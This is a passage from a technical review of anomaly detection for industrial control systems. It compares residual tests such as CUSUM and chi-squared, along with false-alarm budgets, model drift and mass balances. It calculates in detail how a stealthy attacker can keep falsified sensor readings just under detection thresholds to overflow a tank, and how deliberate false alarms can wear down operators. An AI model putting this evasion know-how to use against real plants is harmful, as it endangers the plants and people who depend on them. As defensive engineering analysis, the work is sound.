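| Nonlinear, order 100 | over 5 minutes |

The paper is inconsistent about the middle row. It describes both nonlinear models keeping the pH above 5 during a four-minute attack, which contradicts the time of under three minutes for order 50. The result for order 100 is the same in both accounts. Urbina and colleagues did not test a linear model of order 100, so some of the improvement may come from the higher order rather than from nonlinearity.

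The comparison also covers only thresholds that produced a false alarm about every two minutes or more often, which no control room would tolerate. At a usable threshold, all three times would presumably be shorter. With enough time, the attacker got below 5 against every model. A better model therefore delays the attacker by minutes, which helps only if an operator or an automatic response can stop the acid pump in that time.

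### Learned plant models on newer data

Later evidence does not show that a more flexible model makes a better check. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared GeCo with four neural networks, including Feng and Tian's, on recordings from SWaT and two other testbeds. Shi and colleagues combined each detector's residuals into one number and set an alarm level that 1% of the normal training data exceeded. On later normal data from SWaT, GeCo's number exceeded its alarm level 1.3% of the time, while the neural networks' numbers exceeded theirs 78 to 80% of the time. Shi and colleagues did not establish what had changed in the plant.

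Feng and Tian's method outperformed GeCo on WADI, a water-distribution testbed. GeCo gave a randomly chosen moment of attack a higher score than a randomly chosen normal moment 67.5% of the time, compared with 88.6% for Feng and Tian's method and 50% for guessing. On the third testbed, all five methods scored between 84% and 91%. A plant owner therefore can't pick the right kind of model from published rankings and has to test candidates on the plant's own records.

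Prediction error alone is a poor way to judge those tests. Shi and colleagues adapted one network so that its error on normal data fell by 27%. When they re-estimated the normal spread of the residuals for the adapted network, the share of attack moments it caught at a 1% false-alarm rate dropped from 67% to 50%. With the original estimate, the share rose to 72% instead.

Results from simulators are probably too optimistic as well. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) cites a benchmark of 30 detection methods, 26 of them based on deep learning. Their average scores on two real pilot plants were far below those commonly published for a standard simulated chemical process, and no method was consistently best.

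### Model drift

A model that fits on the day of installation becomes less accurate as deposits build up in pipes, pumps wear and seasons change. *Concept Drift Learning with Alternating Learners* (2017) separates changes in operating conditions, such as temperature and humidity, from changes in how the plant responds, such as those caused by wear. A seasonal change in demand doesn't affect the accuracy of the tank's mass balance, which holds in every season, but an autoregressive model that has only summer records may fail. Wear and fouling can make any of the four kinds of model inaccurate.

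Small changes matter because the predictor repeats the same error at every sample. Suppose deposits make the tank's outflow meter read 4% low. The model then overestimates the change in water level by 2 mm per sample. With a gain of 0.21, the residual settles at about −9.5 mm, so a 9 mm threshold raises alarms more than half the time with no attacker present.

Refitting the process model on recent data can keep it current, but that data may include an attack. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) showed that a detector repeatedly retrained on false readings can come to accept a later attack as normal.

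More limited updating also carries this risk. Shi and colleagues kept the predictors fixed and updated only the mean and spread used as the reference for normal residuals, calculated over a moving 12-hour window. One attack in the SWaT recording lasts ten hours, which fills most of that window. For one neural network, the share of pairs of attack and normal moments that it ranked correctly fell from 81% to 77%, and pausing the updates during periods of frequent alarms brought it back to 80%. GeCo, which had needed no update, fell from 89% to 52% even with the pauses, barely better than guessing. On WADI, updating raised the scores of three neural networks by 20 to 34 percentage points.

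Updating the model only when the residuals had clearly exceeded their old range worked better on average than updating always or never. However, the rule used each complete recording, which is not available while a plant is running. In a trial on short batch processes, only five of the 17 updates it selected helped.

Physical models offer another safeguard because their coefficients represent physical quantities. If refitting the tank model reduces the estimated cross-section from 2 square metres to 1.8, a meter has drifted or somebody has altered a reading, since the tank itself has not changed. The owner can measure the level by hand before accepting the new coefficients. A neural network's weights can't be checked this way, so its owner would have to keep a set of verified old recordings and test every new version on them.

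### When a learned controller leaves the old operating range

A new controller can make a model outdated even if the equipment stays the same. For example, if the tank's old controller ran the pump only at full speed or not at all, the historical data contain nothing about half speed. When a learned controller holds the pump at 50% to save electricity, a model fitted to those data may predict badly enough to trigger alarms on correct readings.

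*DAICS* (2020) describes this failure with a backup pump. If the pump never ran during the training period, the detector treats its normal operation as an anomaly. A backup pump starts rarely and for a known reason, so an operator can dismiss the alarm. But a learned controller could spend much of its time in conditions missing from the old records, because it is often installed to find better ways to run the plant.

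The simulator used to train the policy is itself a process model that covers those conditions, so it could be used for the check. But reinforcement learning favours actions that score well in the simulator, including those that do so only because the simulator is wrong. The policy may therefore steer the real plant towards the conditions where the simulator's predictions are worst.

A safer approach is to compare the levels, flows and pump speeds the policy visits in simulation with those in the plant's records. If the records don't cover some of these conditions, the owner can run the plant through them under supervision and refit the model before the policy takes over. Until then, a mass balance on metered flows is the better predictor, because it holds at any pump speed.

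## Statistical tests on the prediction error

Even a good process model leaves a residual of a few millimetres at almost every sample, so the owner needs a rule for when a residual is too large. The simplest rule is a stateless test, which compares each residual with a threshold τ:

alarm if |r(k)| > τ

In the example tank, the residual has a standard deviation of 3.4 mm. If the noise is Gaussian, about one sample in 370 falls more than 3 standard deviations from zero. With τ at that level, about 10 mm, and a sample every ten seconds, the owner gets a false alarm roughly once an hour. (The 9 mm threshold in the earlier examples allowed for the sensor's noise but not for the uncertainty of the prediction.)

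### Combining several sensors

An owner with many sensors could give each one its own threshold, but the false alarms would add up, and separate thresholds miss unusual combinations of readings. The chi-squared test turns all the residuals into one number:

z(k) = r(k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ r(k), with an alarm if z(k) > α

Here r(k) is the list of residuals, and Σ is their covariance matrix in normal operation, which describes how much each residual varies and how they vary together. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ expresses each residual relative to its normal spread and accounts for correlation. If two residuals normally rise and fall together, a rise in one and an equal fall in the other gives a larger z than the same rise in both. With a single sensor, z is the square of the residual measured in standard deviations, so the tank's threshold becomes α = 9.

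When there is no attack and the noise is Gaussian, z follows a chi-squared distribution whose average equals the number of sensors, m, so the owner can look up α in a table. For two sensors and a false alarm in 1% of samples, Murguia and Ruths give α = 9.21.

Squaring the residuals discards their signs, which an attacker can exploit. *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (Porter, Joshi and colleagues, 2018) shows that false residuals can all push one reading in the same direction while z keeps exactly the distribution it has without an attack, so even a long record of z would look ordinary.

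### Adding up small residuals

A residual of −7 mm is unremarkable in one sample of the tank's data, but ten in a row are very unlikely to be noise. A stateless test treats them as ten separate, acceptable readings. A stateful test accumulates them, and the best-known version is CUSUM:

S(k+1) = max(0, S(k) + |r(k)| − d)

S starts at zero. At each sample, the test adds the size of the residual to S and subtracts a fixed allowance, d. Taking the maximum of the result and zero keeps S from going negative, so a week of small residuals cannot offset the larger residuals of a later attack. When S exceeds τ, the test raises an alarm and resets S to zero.

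For the tank, suppose d is 1 standard deviation and τ is 4. By a rough calculation, this gives about as many false alarms as the stateless test with a threshold of 3 standard deviations. A constant residual of 2 standard deviations never triggers the stateless test, but it adds 1 standard deviation to S at every sample in the CUSUM test, which raises the alarm at the fifth sample, after 50 seconds.

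The allowance d must be larger than the average size of the residual in normal operation. Otherwise S grows even without false readings and eventually reaches any threshold. For Gaussian noise, the average size is 0.8 standard deviations, so d must be larger than that. Murguia and Ruths accumulate z instead of |r| and prove that S stays bounded if the allowance is larger than the number of sensors. In their simulation of a chemical reactor with three sensors, S grew steadily when the allowance was 5% below that limit and stayed bounded when it was 5% above.

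A low d makes the test sensitive to small persistent errors, including errors in the process model. In the tank, a flow meter that is off by 0.1 litres a second shifts the residual by a lasting 2.4 mm, which raises its average size to almost exactly 1 standard deviation. With d at 1, S would no longer tend back towards zero, and the owner would get a false alarm about every ten minutes instead of every hour. An owner who is unsure of the flow meters therefore needs a larger d.

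### Windows and weighted averages

A windowed test adds up z over the last L samples. If successive residuals are independent, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with L × m degrees of freedom, so a table again gives the threshold. CUSUM has no such exact formula, as *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) notes, but numerical approximations can be made as accurate as needed.

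An exponentially weighted average gives recent residuals the most weight and lets older ones fade:

G(k) = β × r(k) + (1 − β) × G(k−1), with an alarm if G(k)² × (2 − β)/β exceeds the threshold

This is the form for one sensor, with r in standard deviations. The weight β lies between 0 and 1, and β = 1 gives the chi-squared test. Because this average keeps the signs of the errors, random errors largely cancel but a constant offset does not. Porter and colleagues point out a weakness: some lasting changes don't raise the average. False readings lower it if they scatter less around the prediction than a real sensor's readings do.

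CUSUM can also keep the signs of the prediction errors. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists a two-sided version with one sum for readings that are too high and another for readings that are too low. (Its formula raises an alarm on the smaller sum, which is presumably a mistake for the larger.) Since signed noise averages zero, d can be set below 0.8 standard deviations, but lowering it also makes the test more sensitive to a biased flow meter.

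### Why a detection rate is no use here

Researchers usually compare detectors by running a set of attacks against them and counting how many each detector catches at a given false alarm rate. This works for broken sensors, because their faults don't depend on the threshold. But an attacker who knows the process model, the test and its threshold makes the perturbation smaller whenever the owner lowers the threshold, to stay below it. The detection rate is then 0% at every threshold, for both good and bad detectors.

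A high detection rate is equally uninformative, because it depends on which attacks the tester tried. If Urbina and colleagues had tried only the crude attacks in their pH experiment, their stateful test would have had a perfect detection rate.

They proposed a different measure, which is still the most useful one for a plant owner. It plots two quantities for each threshold:

- on the vertical axis, the largest deviation that an undetected attacker can cause per unit of time;
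- on the horizontal axis, the expected time between false alarms.

To stay undetected, an attacker must follow the process model closely, which limits the damage. The measure expresses that limit in physical units, such as millimetres per minute. A test whose curve lies below another's allows less damage for the same number of false alarms.

The horizontal value is the average time between false alarms. To measure it, the owner runs the test on attack-free data and divides the length of the recording by the number of alarms. Urbina and colleagues prefer this to a false-alarm rate because the same rate produces more frequent alarms when the test makes decisions more often. At a rate of 0.1%, the test raises a false alarm every 2.8 hours on average if the tank's sensor reports every ten seconds, and every 17 minutes if it reports every second.

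The vertical value comes from a worst-case calculation. Under a stateless test, the received reading can differ from the prediction by τ at every sample. Under CUSUM, if S starts at zero, it can differ by up to τ + d once and by d at every sample after that. Recordings from a working plant are best for counting false alarms, but attacking one is unsafe, so the worst case usually has to come from a simulation or a testbed.

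### How fast the tank can drift

Suppose an attacker keeps the received level exactly 3 standard deviations, or 10 mm, below the prediction. The filter lowers its estimate by 21% of this residual, or 2.1 mm. The next prediction starts from the lower estimate, so the next false reading can be another 2.1 mm lower without increasing the residual. The policy keeps the received level at its target, so the true level rises by 2.1 mm per sample. This rise uses up the 0.3 m margin after 141 samples, or about 24 minutes.

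With CUSUM and d at 1 standard deviation, the attacker can sustain a residual of only 3.4 mm. The drift is 0.7 mm per sample, and the margin lasts about 71 minutes. The table extends the calculation to the other tests, with settings that produce roughly one false alarm an hour or fewer. It leaves out the small head start an attacker gets from one larger initial residual.

| Test | Constant residual that raises no alarm | Drift per sample | Time to use up the margin | Largest single residual that passes after a quiet period |
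|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless, τ = 3 standard deviations | 10 mm | 2.1 mm | 24 minutes | 10 mm |
| Windowed chi-squared, 10 samples | 5.5 mm | 1.2 mm | 43 minutes | 18 mm |
| CUSUM, d = 1, τ = 4 standard deviations | 3.4 mm | 0.7 mm | 71 minutes | 17 mm |
| Exponentially weighted average, β = 0.1 | 2.3 mm | 0.5 mm | 103 minutes | 23 mm |

The tests that slow the drift most also let through larger single errors. For a policy with a high local gain, one reading that is 20 mm wrong may do more harm than a slow drift. An owner can limit both kinds of error by running a stateless test alongside a stateful one, but this causes some extra false alarms.

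Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms also helps the attacker less with CUSUM than with a stateless test. To get only one false alarm a day, the owner has to raise the stateless threshold to about 3.9 standard deviations, and the attacker then needs only 18 minutes. The CUSUM threshold has to rise from 4 to about 7, but the drift stays at 0.7 mm per sample because it depends only on d. The higher CUSUM threshold allows the attacker a larger first step, which saves a minute or less.

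### Tests on a tank, a water facility and a simulated grid

Urbina and colleagues found that most of the earlier detectors they surveyed used stateless tests, and they applied their measure in three settings to see whether that was a good choice.

In one tank of the SWaT testbed, the controller closed the inlet valve when the reported level reached a high mark 0.3 m below the rim. The tank overflows if the true level is more than 0.3 m above the reported level at that moment. An owner can check whether an attack could cause this by calculating how far apart an attacker could push the two levels during one filling without being detected.

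The experiments included 20 undetected attacks, averaging 40 minutes each, and eight hours of normal operation for counting false alarms. With the stateless test, the attacks could overflow the tank except at very low thresholds, which caused many false alarms. CUSUM, with d set to 2 mm, prevented an overflow at a threshold that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes. That is only about three false alarms in eight hours, so the true average interval could plausibly be anything from one hour to half a day. The difference between the two tests is much more certain than the false-alarm interval.

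For the second setting, Urbina and colleagues used recorded traffic from the US water facility to calculate how far undetected ten-minute attacks could have moved the signals. CUSUM again allowed less deviation than the stateless test. As in the example tank, once S had reached its threshold, a higher threshold made no further difference. The comparison only covered intervals of up to about 17 minutes between false alarms on a single signal, and a facility with hundreds of monitored signals would need far longer intervals.

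The earlier result that a correlated signal further limits what an attacker can do comes from the same recordings and held under both kinds of test. Urbina and colleagues found 4,310 pairs of signals with statistically significant correlations. For the experiment, they used a pair with one of the strongest correlations, 0.9996.

A correlation that high is close to having a second sensor, so most pairs would probably help less. Two signals can also move together for no physical reason, such as when both follow the daily cycle of demand. An owner who relies on such a pair will get false alarms when the pattern changes.

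The third setting was a simulation of power-grid frequency, which the controller has to keep near 60 Hz as demand changes. CUSUM did better than the stateless test with both process models, except at thresholds so low that they caused a false alarm every two or three seconds.

Proportional control responds to the present error, while proportional-integral control also responds to the sum of past errors. In a comparison of the two, an attacker who controlled the actuator made the frequency deviate from 60 Hz. The integral term gradually compensated and brought the frequency back to 60 Hz, but under proportional control the deviation remained.

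When the attacker altered the sensor readings instead, the lasting deviation was the same under both control laws. An integral term drives the received reading to the target, so if the reading is false, the controller brings the false value to 60 Hz and leaves the true frequency off by the size of the perturbation. A learned controller that steers its readings to a target would have the same weakness, even if it had learned to compensate well for disturbances.

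Temporary deviations can also cause harm. Urbina and colleagues note that a sudden change of more than 0.5 Hz can damage generators and disconnect parts of the grid. A grid owner should therefore calculate the largest temporary deviation as well as the final one.

### Choosing a test

Later work supports stateful tests against slow attacks, but it also shows that the advantage depends on the settings. Murguia and Ruths compared chi-squared and CUSUM tests for plants that settle by themselves after a disturbance. In such plants the error in the state estimate levels off instead of growing without end as it does in the tank. The ratio between their bounds on the final error is:

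(bound under chi-squared) / (bound under CUSUM) = √(α/b)

Here α is the chi-squared threshold, and b is the allowance that CUSUM subtracts from z. For two sensors and false alarms in 1 to 10% of samples, they state that the chi-squared bound is at least twice as large as the CUSUM bound, but their formula gives a ratio between 1.5 and 2.1. In the reactor simulation the ratio was 1.28, because they set b at twice its minimum. With b just above the minimum, it would have been close to 1.8.

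Those false-alarm rates are also far too high for practice. The reactor tests used 2%, which for the example tank would mean a false alarm every eight minutes. At lower rates, α has to rise but b can stay the same, so CUSUM's advantage should be larger in a real plant than in these examples.

Porter and colleagues object to comparisons based only on the final error, because these overlook attacks with large residuals over a short time. They calculated the range of estimation errors that an attacker could cause without raising an alarm, for false-alarm rates between 1 and 30%. This approach is better suited to a plant with little margin, where even a brief error can do harm. Anand and colleagues describe methods that compute the worst case for windowed, CUSUM and exponentially weighted tests by linear programming, a standard and fast optimisation method. Owners with a linear process model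 can therefore compare the tests for their own plant instead of relying on a general ranking. The calculation needs a time limit, for which the review finds no general rule. The interval between manual level measurements would be a sensible choice, since a manual measurement would expose the drift.

Textbook thresholds for any of these tests may give the wrong number of false alarms. They are calculated as if successive residuals were independent, which is true for a Kalman filter with a correct model and correct noise figures. With a hand-picked gain or an imperfect model, one large residual tends to follow another. Porter and colleagues therefore set their thresholds by simulating a million attack-free steps and counting the alarms. Recorded plant data would be better, if the owner has enough of it.

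All these worst cases also assume an attacker who never sets off an alarm. *Filtering Approaches for Dealing with Noise in Anomaly Detection* (2019) considers attackers who cause alarms only as often as noise normally does. These attackers can do more damage because nothing limits the size of a perturbation that sets off an alarm. In the tank, a single reading 500 mm too low would shift the state estimate by 105 mm, a third of the margin. If the operators are used to one false alarm an hour and dismiss it, the attacker can repeat this an hour later. The owner can prevent such jumps by keeping any reading that raises an alarm out of the state estimate until someone has checked it.

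## False alarms and the operator's workload

An operator who dismisses a false alarm every hour may also dismiss a real one. The alarm rate depends mostly on the threshold. The example tank's sensor sends a reading every ten seconds, so the check runs 8,640 times a day.

| Threshold, in standard deviations | False alarms a day, one signal | False alarms a day, 100 signals | Time an undetected drift needs to use up the margin |
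|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23 | 2,300 | 24 minutes |
| 4 | 0.55 | 55 | 18 minutes |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 14 minutes |

These figures assume a stateless test and independent Gaussian residuals. Raising the threshold from 3 to 5 standard deviations cuts false alarms by a factor of about 4,700 but leaves the defender about ten minutes less to respond. The lost time matters if somebody has to drive to a manual valve, but much less if the control room can shut the inlet remotely. The loss is even smaller with CUSUM, because a higher threshold barely speeds up the drift.

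### How many alarms an operator can handle

The usual limits on alarm rates come from ISA-18.2, a standard of the International Society of Automation, and EEMUA 191, a guide by an association of equipment users. According to *How to Solve Common Problems with Industrial Alarm Systems*, by Dunn and Sands, fewer than six alarms an hour per operator is very likely acceptable, 12 is about the most a person can manage, and more than 30 is very likely too many. Dunn and Sands, who both chair the ISA committee on alarm management, acknowledge that not everyone agrees with these numbers.

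The Institution of Chemical Engineers' safety centre explains the lower figure in *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021). An operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act on it and see the process respond, which allows six alarms an hour, or 144 a day.

At 3 standard deviations, 100 signals produce 97 false alarms an hour, three times the rate that Dunn and Sands consider too demanding. At 4, they produce 55 a day, which uses up more than a third of the daily allowance of 144 before any ordinary alarms are counted. Many control rooms have no capacity for these extra alarms, since rates above a thousand a day are common in chemical plants, according to Chemical Engineering's *Facts at your Fingertips*.

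### Why most alarms are false

Even a low false-alarm rate produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. This is the base-rate problem. The share of alarms that are real is:

detected attacks / (detected attacks + false alarms)

At a threshold of 4 standard deviations, one signal gives about 200 false alarms a year. If that signal is attacked once a year and the check catches the attack, about one alarm in 200 is real. If the plant has 100 such signals and still only one attack a year, about one alarm in 20,000 is real.

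Catching more attacks hardly helps. A check that misses every second attack has one real alarm in 400 instead of one in 200. Reducing false alarms helps far more: at 5 standard deviations, the single signal gives about two false alarms a year, so roughly one alarm in three is real. (This counts each attack as one alarm. A crude attack that keeps the residual high would raise many in a row, which makes it easier to recognise.)

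### Why real plants do worse than the calculation

Real residuals usually have heavier tails than a Gaussian distribution. Suppose that in 1% of the tank's samples, turbulence or air bubbles make the residual's standard deviation three times as large. With a threshold of 3 ordinary standard deviations, false alarms only about double, from 23 to 50 a day. With a threshold of 4, they rise from 0.55 to 16 a day, and with a threshold of 5, from 0.005 to 8. To get back to 0.55 a day, the owner would need a threshold of about 8.2 standard deviations, and an undetected drift would then use up the margin in under nine minutes.

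So the trade-off in the first table depends on the part of the distribution that the owner knows least about. The owner could instead count alarms in recorded data, but this takes a long record, because a month of data is too little to confirm a rate of one false alarm in 200 days.

Sensor drift has a similar effect. If one of the tank's flow meters is off by 0.1 litres a second, it causes a lasting residual of 2.4 mm. With the alarm threshold at 4 standard deviations, this raises false alarms from one every two days to about four a day. Maintenance also causes false alarms, because the level reading changes when a technician takes out the sensor to clean it, even though the water level stays the same. Start-ups and shutdowns can cause them too, because a model fitted to steady operation may not cover the conditions they involve.

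Alarms on different signals also tend to arrive together. If a pump trips, the residuals for flow, pressure and level may all cross their thresholds within a minute. This clustering doesn't change the average number of alarms per day, which is the sum of the rates for each signal whether or not the signals are independent. But 55 alarms that would be a nuisance if spread over a day are useless to the operator if they arrive within ten minutes. The IChemE Safety Centre counts more than about ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood and recommends that a plant spend less than 1% of its time in flood, or about 14 minutes a day.

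### Alarm rates in a live water utility and on test data

The best evidence from normal operation comes from a project at Greater Cincinnati Water Works, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) evaluated in *Water Security Initiative* (2014). From January 2008 to June 2010, CANARY software monitored 69 streams of water-quality data from 15 stations for unusual patterns. It was looking for contaminated water rather than false readings, so its detection rate provides little evidence about attacks on sensors. But the operators' workload is comparable because they had to investigate each alert in much the same way.

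Alerts fell from 154 in the first month to 19 in the last as the sensors and the software improved. When the EPA reran the last six months of data with the final settings, the average was 15 alerts a month, or one per data stream every four to five months. That is close to the rate calculated for the tank at 5 standard deviations. The average was much higher than the project team had expected, but the utility found it sustainable. By the end, staff followed the investigation procedure for 97% of alerts.

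Only 5% of all alerts over two and a half years came from real incidents of unusual water quality. CANARY detected 69% of the 49 incidents. None of them was contamination, which the system was meant to detect, so every alert was false as a contamination warning.

The median alert took 4.5 minutes to dismiss, but none needed the full procedure, which took 118 to 191 minutes in drills, much of it spent inspecting the site. At 4.5 minutes each, the 55 daily alarms from 100 signals would take about four hours of work a day. At two hours each, they would occupy more than four people around the clock.

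The low alert rate also came with long delays. In the four incidents whose origin the utility could trace, CANARY took a median of 1.6 hours to raise an alert after the unusual water reached a station. That would be too slow to protect a tank that can overflow in 24 minutes. The event-detection system was also unavailable for 3,795 hours, more than five months.

*Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) reports that two detectors raised no false alarms during normal operation of the SWaT testbed. Both check relations that the process should always satisfy, and one had run since a hacking exercise in 2017. However, an alarm with a natural cause did not count as false, because the detectors cannot distinguish natural causes from attacks. An operator would still have had to investigate any such alarm.

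*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* takes a more useful approach by fixing the number of false alarms first. Its detectors make up to one decision every 30 seconds, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces up to about three false alarms a day, and 1% produces up to about 29. Each detector covers many signals at once, so these counts apply to the whole plant rather than to each signal.

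On recordings from a real sodium test loop, with the false-alarm limit at 0.1%, the best of four older statistical methods flagged essentially all altered samples for seven of nine kinds of disturbance. The better of two neural networks flagged at most 12% of altered samples for any kind. No detector caught replayed readings. These results are probably optimistic for a working plant because the thresholds were set using the detectors' training data, the recordings contained no start-ups or shutdowns, and the disturbances were not designed to evade the detectors.

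### How the choice of metric changes the winner

*ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of industrial security datasets, finds that studies rarely report false alarms per unit of time. Detectors with similar scores on the common metrics can differ widely in how many alarms they raise and how late they raise them. Some studies also choose the alarm threshold after the test, using the labelled test data, which a plant owner can't do.

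In *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS* (2026), Lenz, Raab and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University in Germany wanted one detector to cover both the network traffic and the physical process. Their first design needed labels such as "low" or "high" instead of continuous readings, so they compared several ways of dividing the readings into bins. The best method depended on the metric, even on benchmark data where they knew the attacks in advance.

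One of these methods divides the readings at quantiles, so that each bin holds an equal share. Its results were:

| Metric | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all samples classified correctly | 77% |
| Precision | share of flagged samples that belonged to an attack | 71% |
| Recall | share of attack samples flagged | 0%, after rounding |

This detector flagged almost nothing. About 77% of the samples were normal, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have had about the same accuracy. A buyer who saw only the first two rows might still think this detector useful. The two other methods had a recall of 15% and 16%.

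Lenz and colleagues then tried a language model as the detector, hoping to avoid setting parameters by hand. Monitoring all of SWaT at once needed more memory than their 96 GB machine had, so they gave the model one subprocess at a time. It raised alerts almost constantly on every subprocess except one whose readings varied little. These alerts made the attacks impossible to pick out, a failure that recall alone would not show, because a detector that always raises alerts has perfect recall. They also could not work out why the model had raised any particular alert.

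These experiments were exploratory, so they don't rule out a better detector based on a language model, but they do suggest asking for evidence before buying one. Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* advises buyers to ask which metric the vendor tuned the product for. A plant owner would learn more by asking how many alarms a day the product raises on the plant's own records, and how far an attacker could move the process without triggering an alarm.

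The Aachen group also simulated a plant that switches from wired to wireless links. Radio disturbance raised the spread in message timing on one link from 0.37 to 1.47 milliseconds, enough to cause false alarms in a detector that looks for irregular timing. This change would not affect a mass balance on a tank sampled every ten seconds.

### How operators treat alarms

Dunn and Sands describe operators acknowledging an alarm with their backs to the console. They attribute this to chattering alarms, which switch on and off repeatedly as a value hovers around its threshold. Other alarms stay on so long that nobody reads them. One reportedly stayed on for 13 years. The IChemE Safety Centre expects operators who see too many alarms in normal operation to stop believing them and ignore them out of habit.

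Those are the judgments of experienced engineers rather than measurements, but interviews partly support them. In *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) interviewed 18 people who protect industrial control systems and found that they often struggled to diagnose alarms. AI-based detectors were uncommon, partly because plants collected too little data and practitioners had little trust in vendors' technology.

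Office networks have the same problem. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 security practitioners and interviews with 21 analysts. The survey respondents confirmed that their tools raised many false alarms. The paper distinguishes false alarms from benign triggers, where the tool correctly detects something legitimate. An alarm caused by cleaning the tank's level sensor is a benign trigger, because the reading really does disagree with the model. A better statistical test won't remove such alarms, but showing the operator the maintenance schedule next to the alarm might.

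A learned controller may make the operator's task harder. *Managing the unexpected* (2025), a study of control-room operators, points out that automation leaves operators disengaged until an alarm sounds, when their role suddenly becomes critical. An operator who has not adjusted the outlet pump for weeks then has to decide within minutes whether the policy, the sensor or the model is wrong.

CSET's *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* warns that attackers can cause false alarms on purpose, so that alarm fatigue makes operators pay less attention when the real attack comes. A sudden increase in false alarms therefore needs an explanation before anyone raises the alarm threshold.

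### Reducing alarms without helping the attacker

**Persistence rules** raise an alarm only if the residual stays high for several samples. If the tank's check requires two residuals in a row above 3 standard deviations, independent noise causes an alarm about once every 16 days instead of once an hour. But the rule alone does not limit the size of a single false reading. *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection* (2018) likewise objects that alarm filters for robots may suppress true alarms that occur only once.

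A second limit fixes this. Suppose the check raises an alarm after two residuals in a row above 3 standard deviations, or after a single one above 5. An attacker can then alternate between residuals just under 5 and just under 3, which average about 4, so the margin lasts 18 minutes, the same as with a plain threshold of 4. But there are fewer false alarms, 0.07 a day instead of 0.55. This advantage shrinks if large errors come in bursts, as they would with air bubbles that last a minute.

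**Grouping** combines related alarms into one message. Dunn and Sands recommend keeping an alarm active for a short time after the value returns to normal. A 60-second delay turns a cluster of chattering alarms into one. In the tank, however, the water also takes 60 seconds to reach the rim when the outlet is shut. Grouping could also hide an attack on one signal behind a familiar nuisance alarm on another, so the message should list every signal involved, and the alarm should sound again when a new signal joins the group.

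**Thresholds by operating mode** allow larger residuals during start-up or cleaning and stay tight during normal operation. An attacker then has a reason to wait for a looser mode or to trick the check into applying the looser threshold at other times. The owner can prevent the second by taking the mode from the operator's entry or the command record rather than from sensor readings that an attacker may be able to alter.

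The looser setting should also expire automatically. *Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Digital Control System* (2023) describes a particle accelerator where operators had to remember which alarms they had bypassed. One operator forgot about a bypassed alarm until noticing that something was wrong with the system.

Alarms that include an explanation take less time to investigate. In earlier work, Fung, Zeng and Bauer note that detectors based on machine learning do not identify which sensor or actuator an attacker has manipulated. A process model is more helpful because its residual has a physical meaning, such as "the level is 40 mm lower than predicted from the flows". But the instrument with the large residual is not always the faulty one. If the tank's outflow meter is wrong, the predicted level is also wrong, and the residual appears on a level sensor that is working correctly.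 An attacker could use this to send the technician to the wrong instrument, so the alarm message should name all three instruments in the mass balance.

**Operator feedback** lets the detector learn from dismissed alarms. In *DAICS*, a technician who recognises a false alarm can have the detector retune itself to accept the new condition. This works only if the technician can tell a harmless change from an attack, and mistakes are easy to overlook when real attacks are rare. If one alarm in 200 is real, a technician who marks every alarm as false is right 99.5% of the time, but the one mistake retunes the detector to accept the attack. As with refitting the process model, the technician should take a manual level reading before retuning the detector.

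## Mass, energy and power balances across a plant

A predictor that corrects itself after every reading gradually follows a false one. Checks based on conservation laws avoid this weakness because the owner can use them to compare sensors with each other over any period. Any water or energy that flows into a piece of equipment must either flow out or stay stored inside it.

### A tank balance over ten minutes

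The example tank's process model is this balance for a single sample. Over a longer period, it becomes:

area × change in level = volume in − volume out

If the inflow meter records 6,000 litres over ten minutes and the outflow meter records 5,880 litres, the other 120 litres should raise the level by 60 mm.

| | Honest level reading | Falsified level reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rise implied by the flow meters | 60 mm | 60 mm |
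| Rise reported by the level sensor | 57 mm | 2 mm |
| Imbalance | 3 mm | 58 mm |

Noise alone gives the imbalance a standard deviation of about 7 mm, with 4.2 mm coming from the two level readings and 5.5 mm from the 60 flow-meter samples. An imbalance of 3 mm is therefore ordinary, while 58 mm is more than eight standard deviations.

The same attack is harder to detect with the Kalman filter. The flows imply a rise of only 1 mm per sample, and an attacker who can compute the filter's predictions can keep the residual just under 5 mm, half the threshold of the stateless test.

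Energy balances work the same way. If a heat exchanger cools 2 litres of water a second from 80 to 60 °C, a cold stream of 4 litres a second should warm by 10 °C. This relates the readings of two flow meters and four thermometers. The balance is less exact than the tank's because some heat escapes into the room, and it holds only after the metal has stopped warming up.

### Data reconciliation in chemical plants

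Several balances that share meters can often identify a faulty instrument, which a single balance can't do. Chemical engineers have worked on this for decades. Tamhane and Mah (1985), in *Data Reconciliation and Gross Error Detection in Chemical Process Networks*, start from the fact that random errors, and possibly gross errors, generally keep measured flows from satisfying the balances. A gross error is one that noise doesn't explain. *Gross Error Detection Maximising the Use of Data with UBA* (2015), on oil and gas metering, lists miscalibrated, damaged and fouled meters as typical causes.

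Data reconciliation adjusts the readings as little as possible until every balance closes. It weights each adjustment by the meter's noise, so a precise meter moves less than a noisy one. In symbols, it minimises

sum over all meters of (adjustment / standard deviation of the meter's noise)²

*Deconstructing Principal Component Analysis Using a Data Reconciliation Perspective* (2015) sets this out for a plant in steady state, with the balances collected in a constraint matrix. If M is that matrix, y the list of readings and V the covariance of their noise, the true flows satisfy Mx = 0, and the reconciled flows are:

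x̂ = y − VMᵀ(MVMᵀ)⁻¹My

The product My is the list of imbalances. The rest of the formula divides them among the meters.

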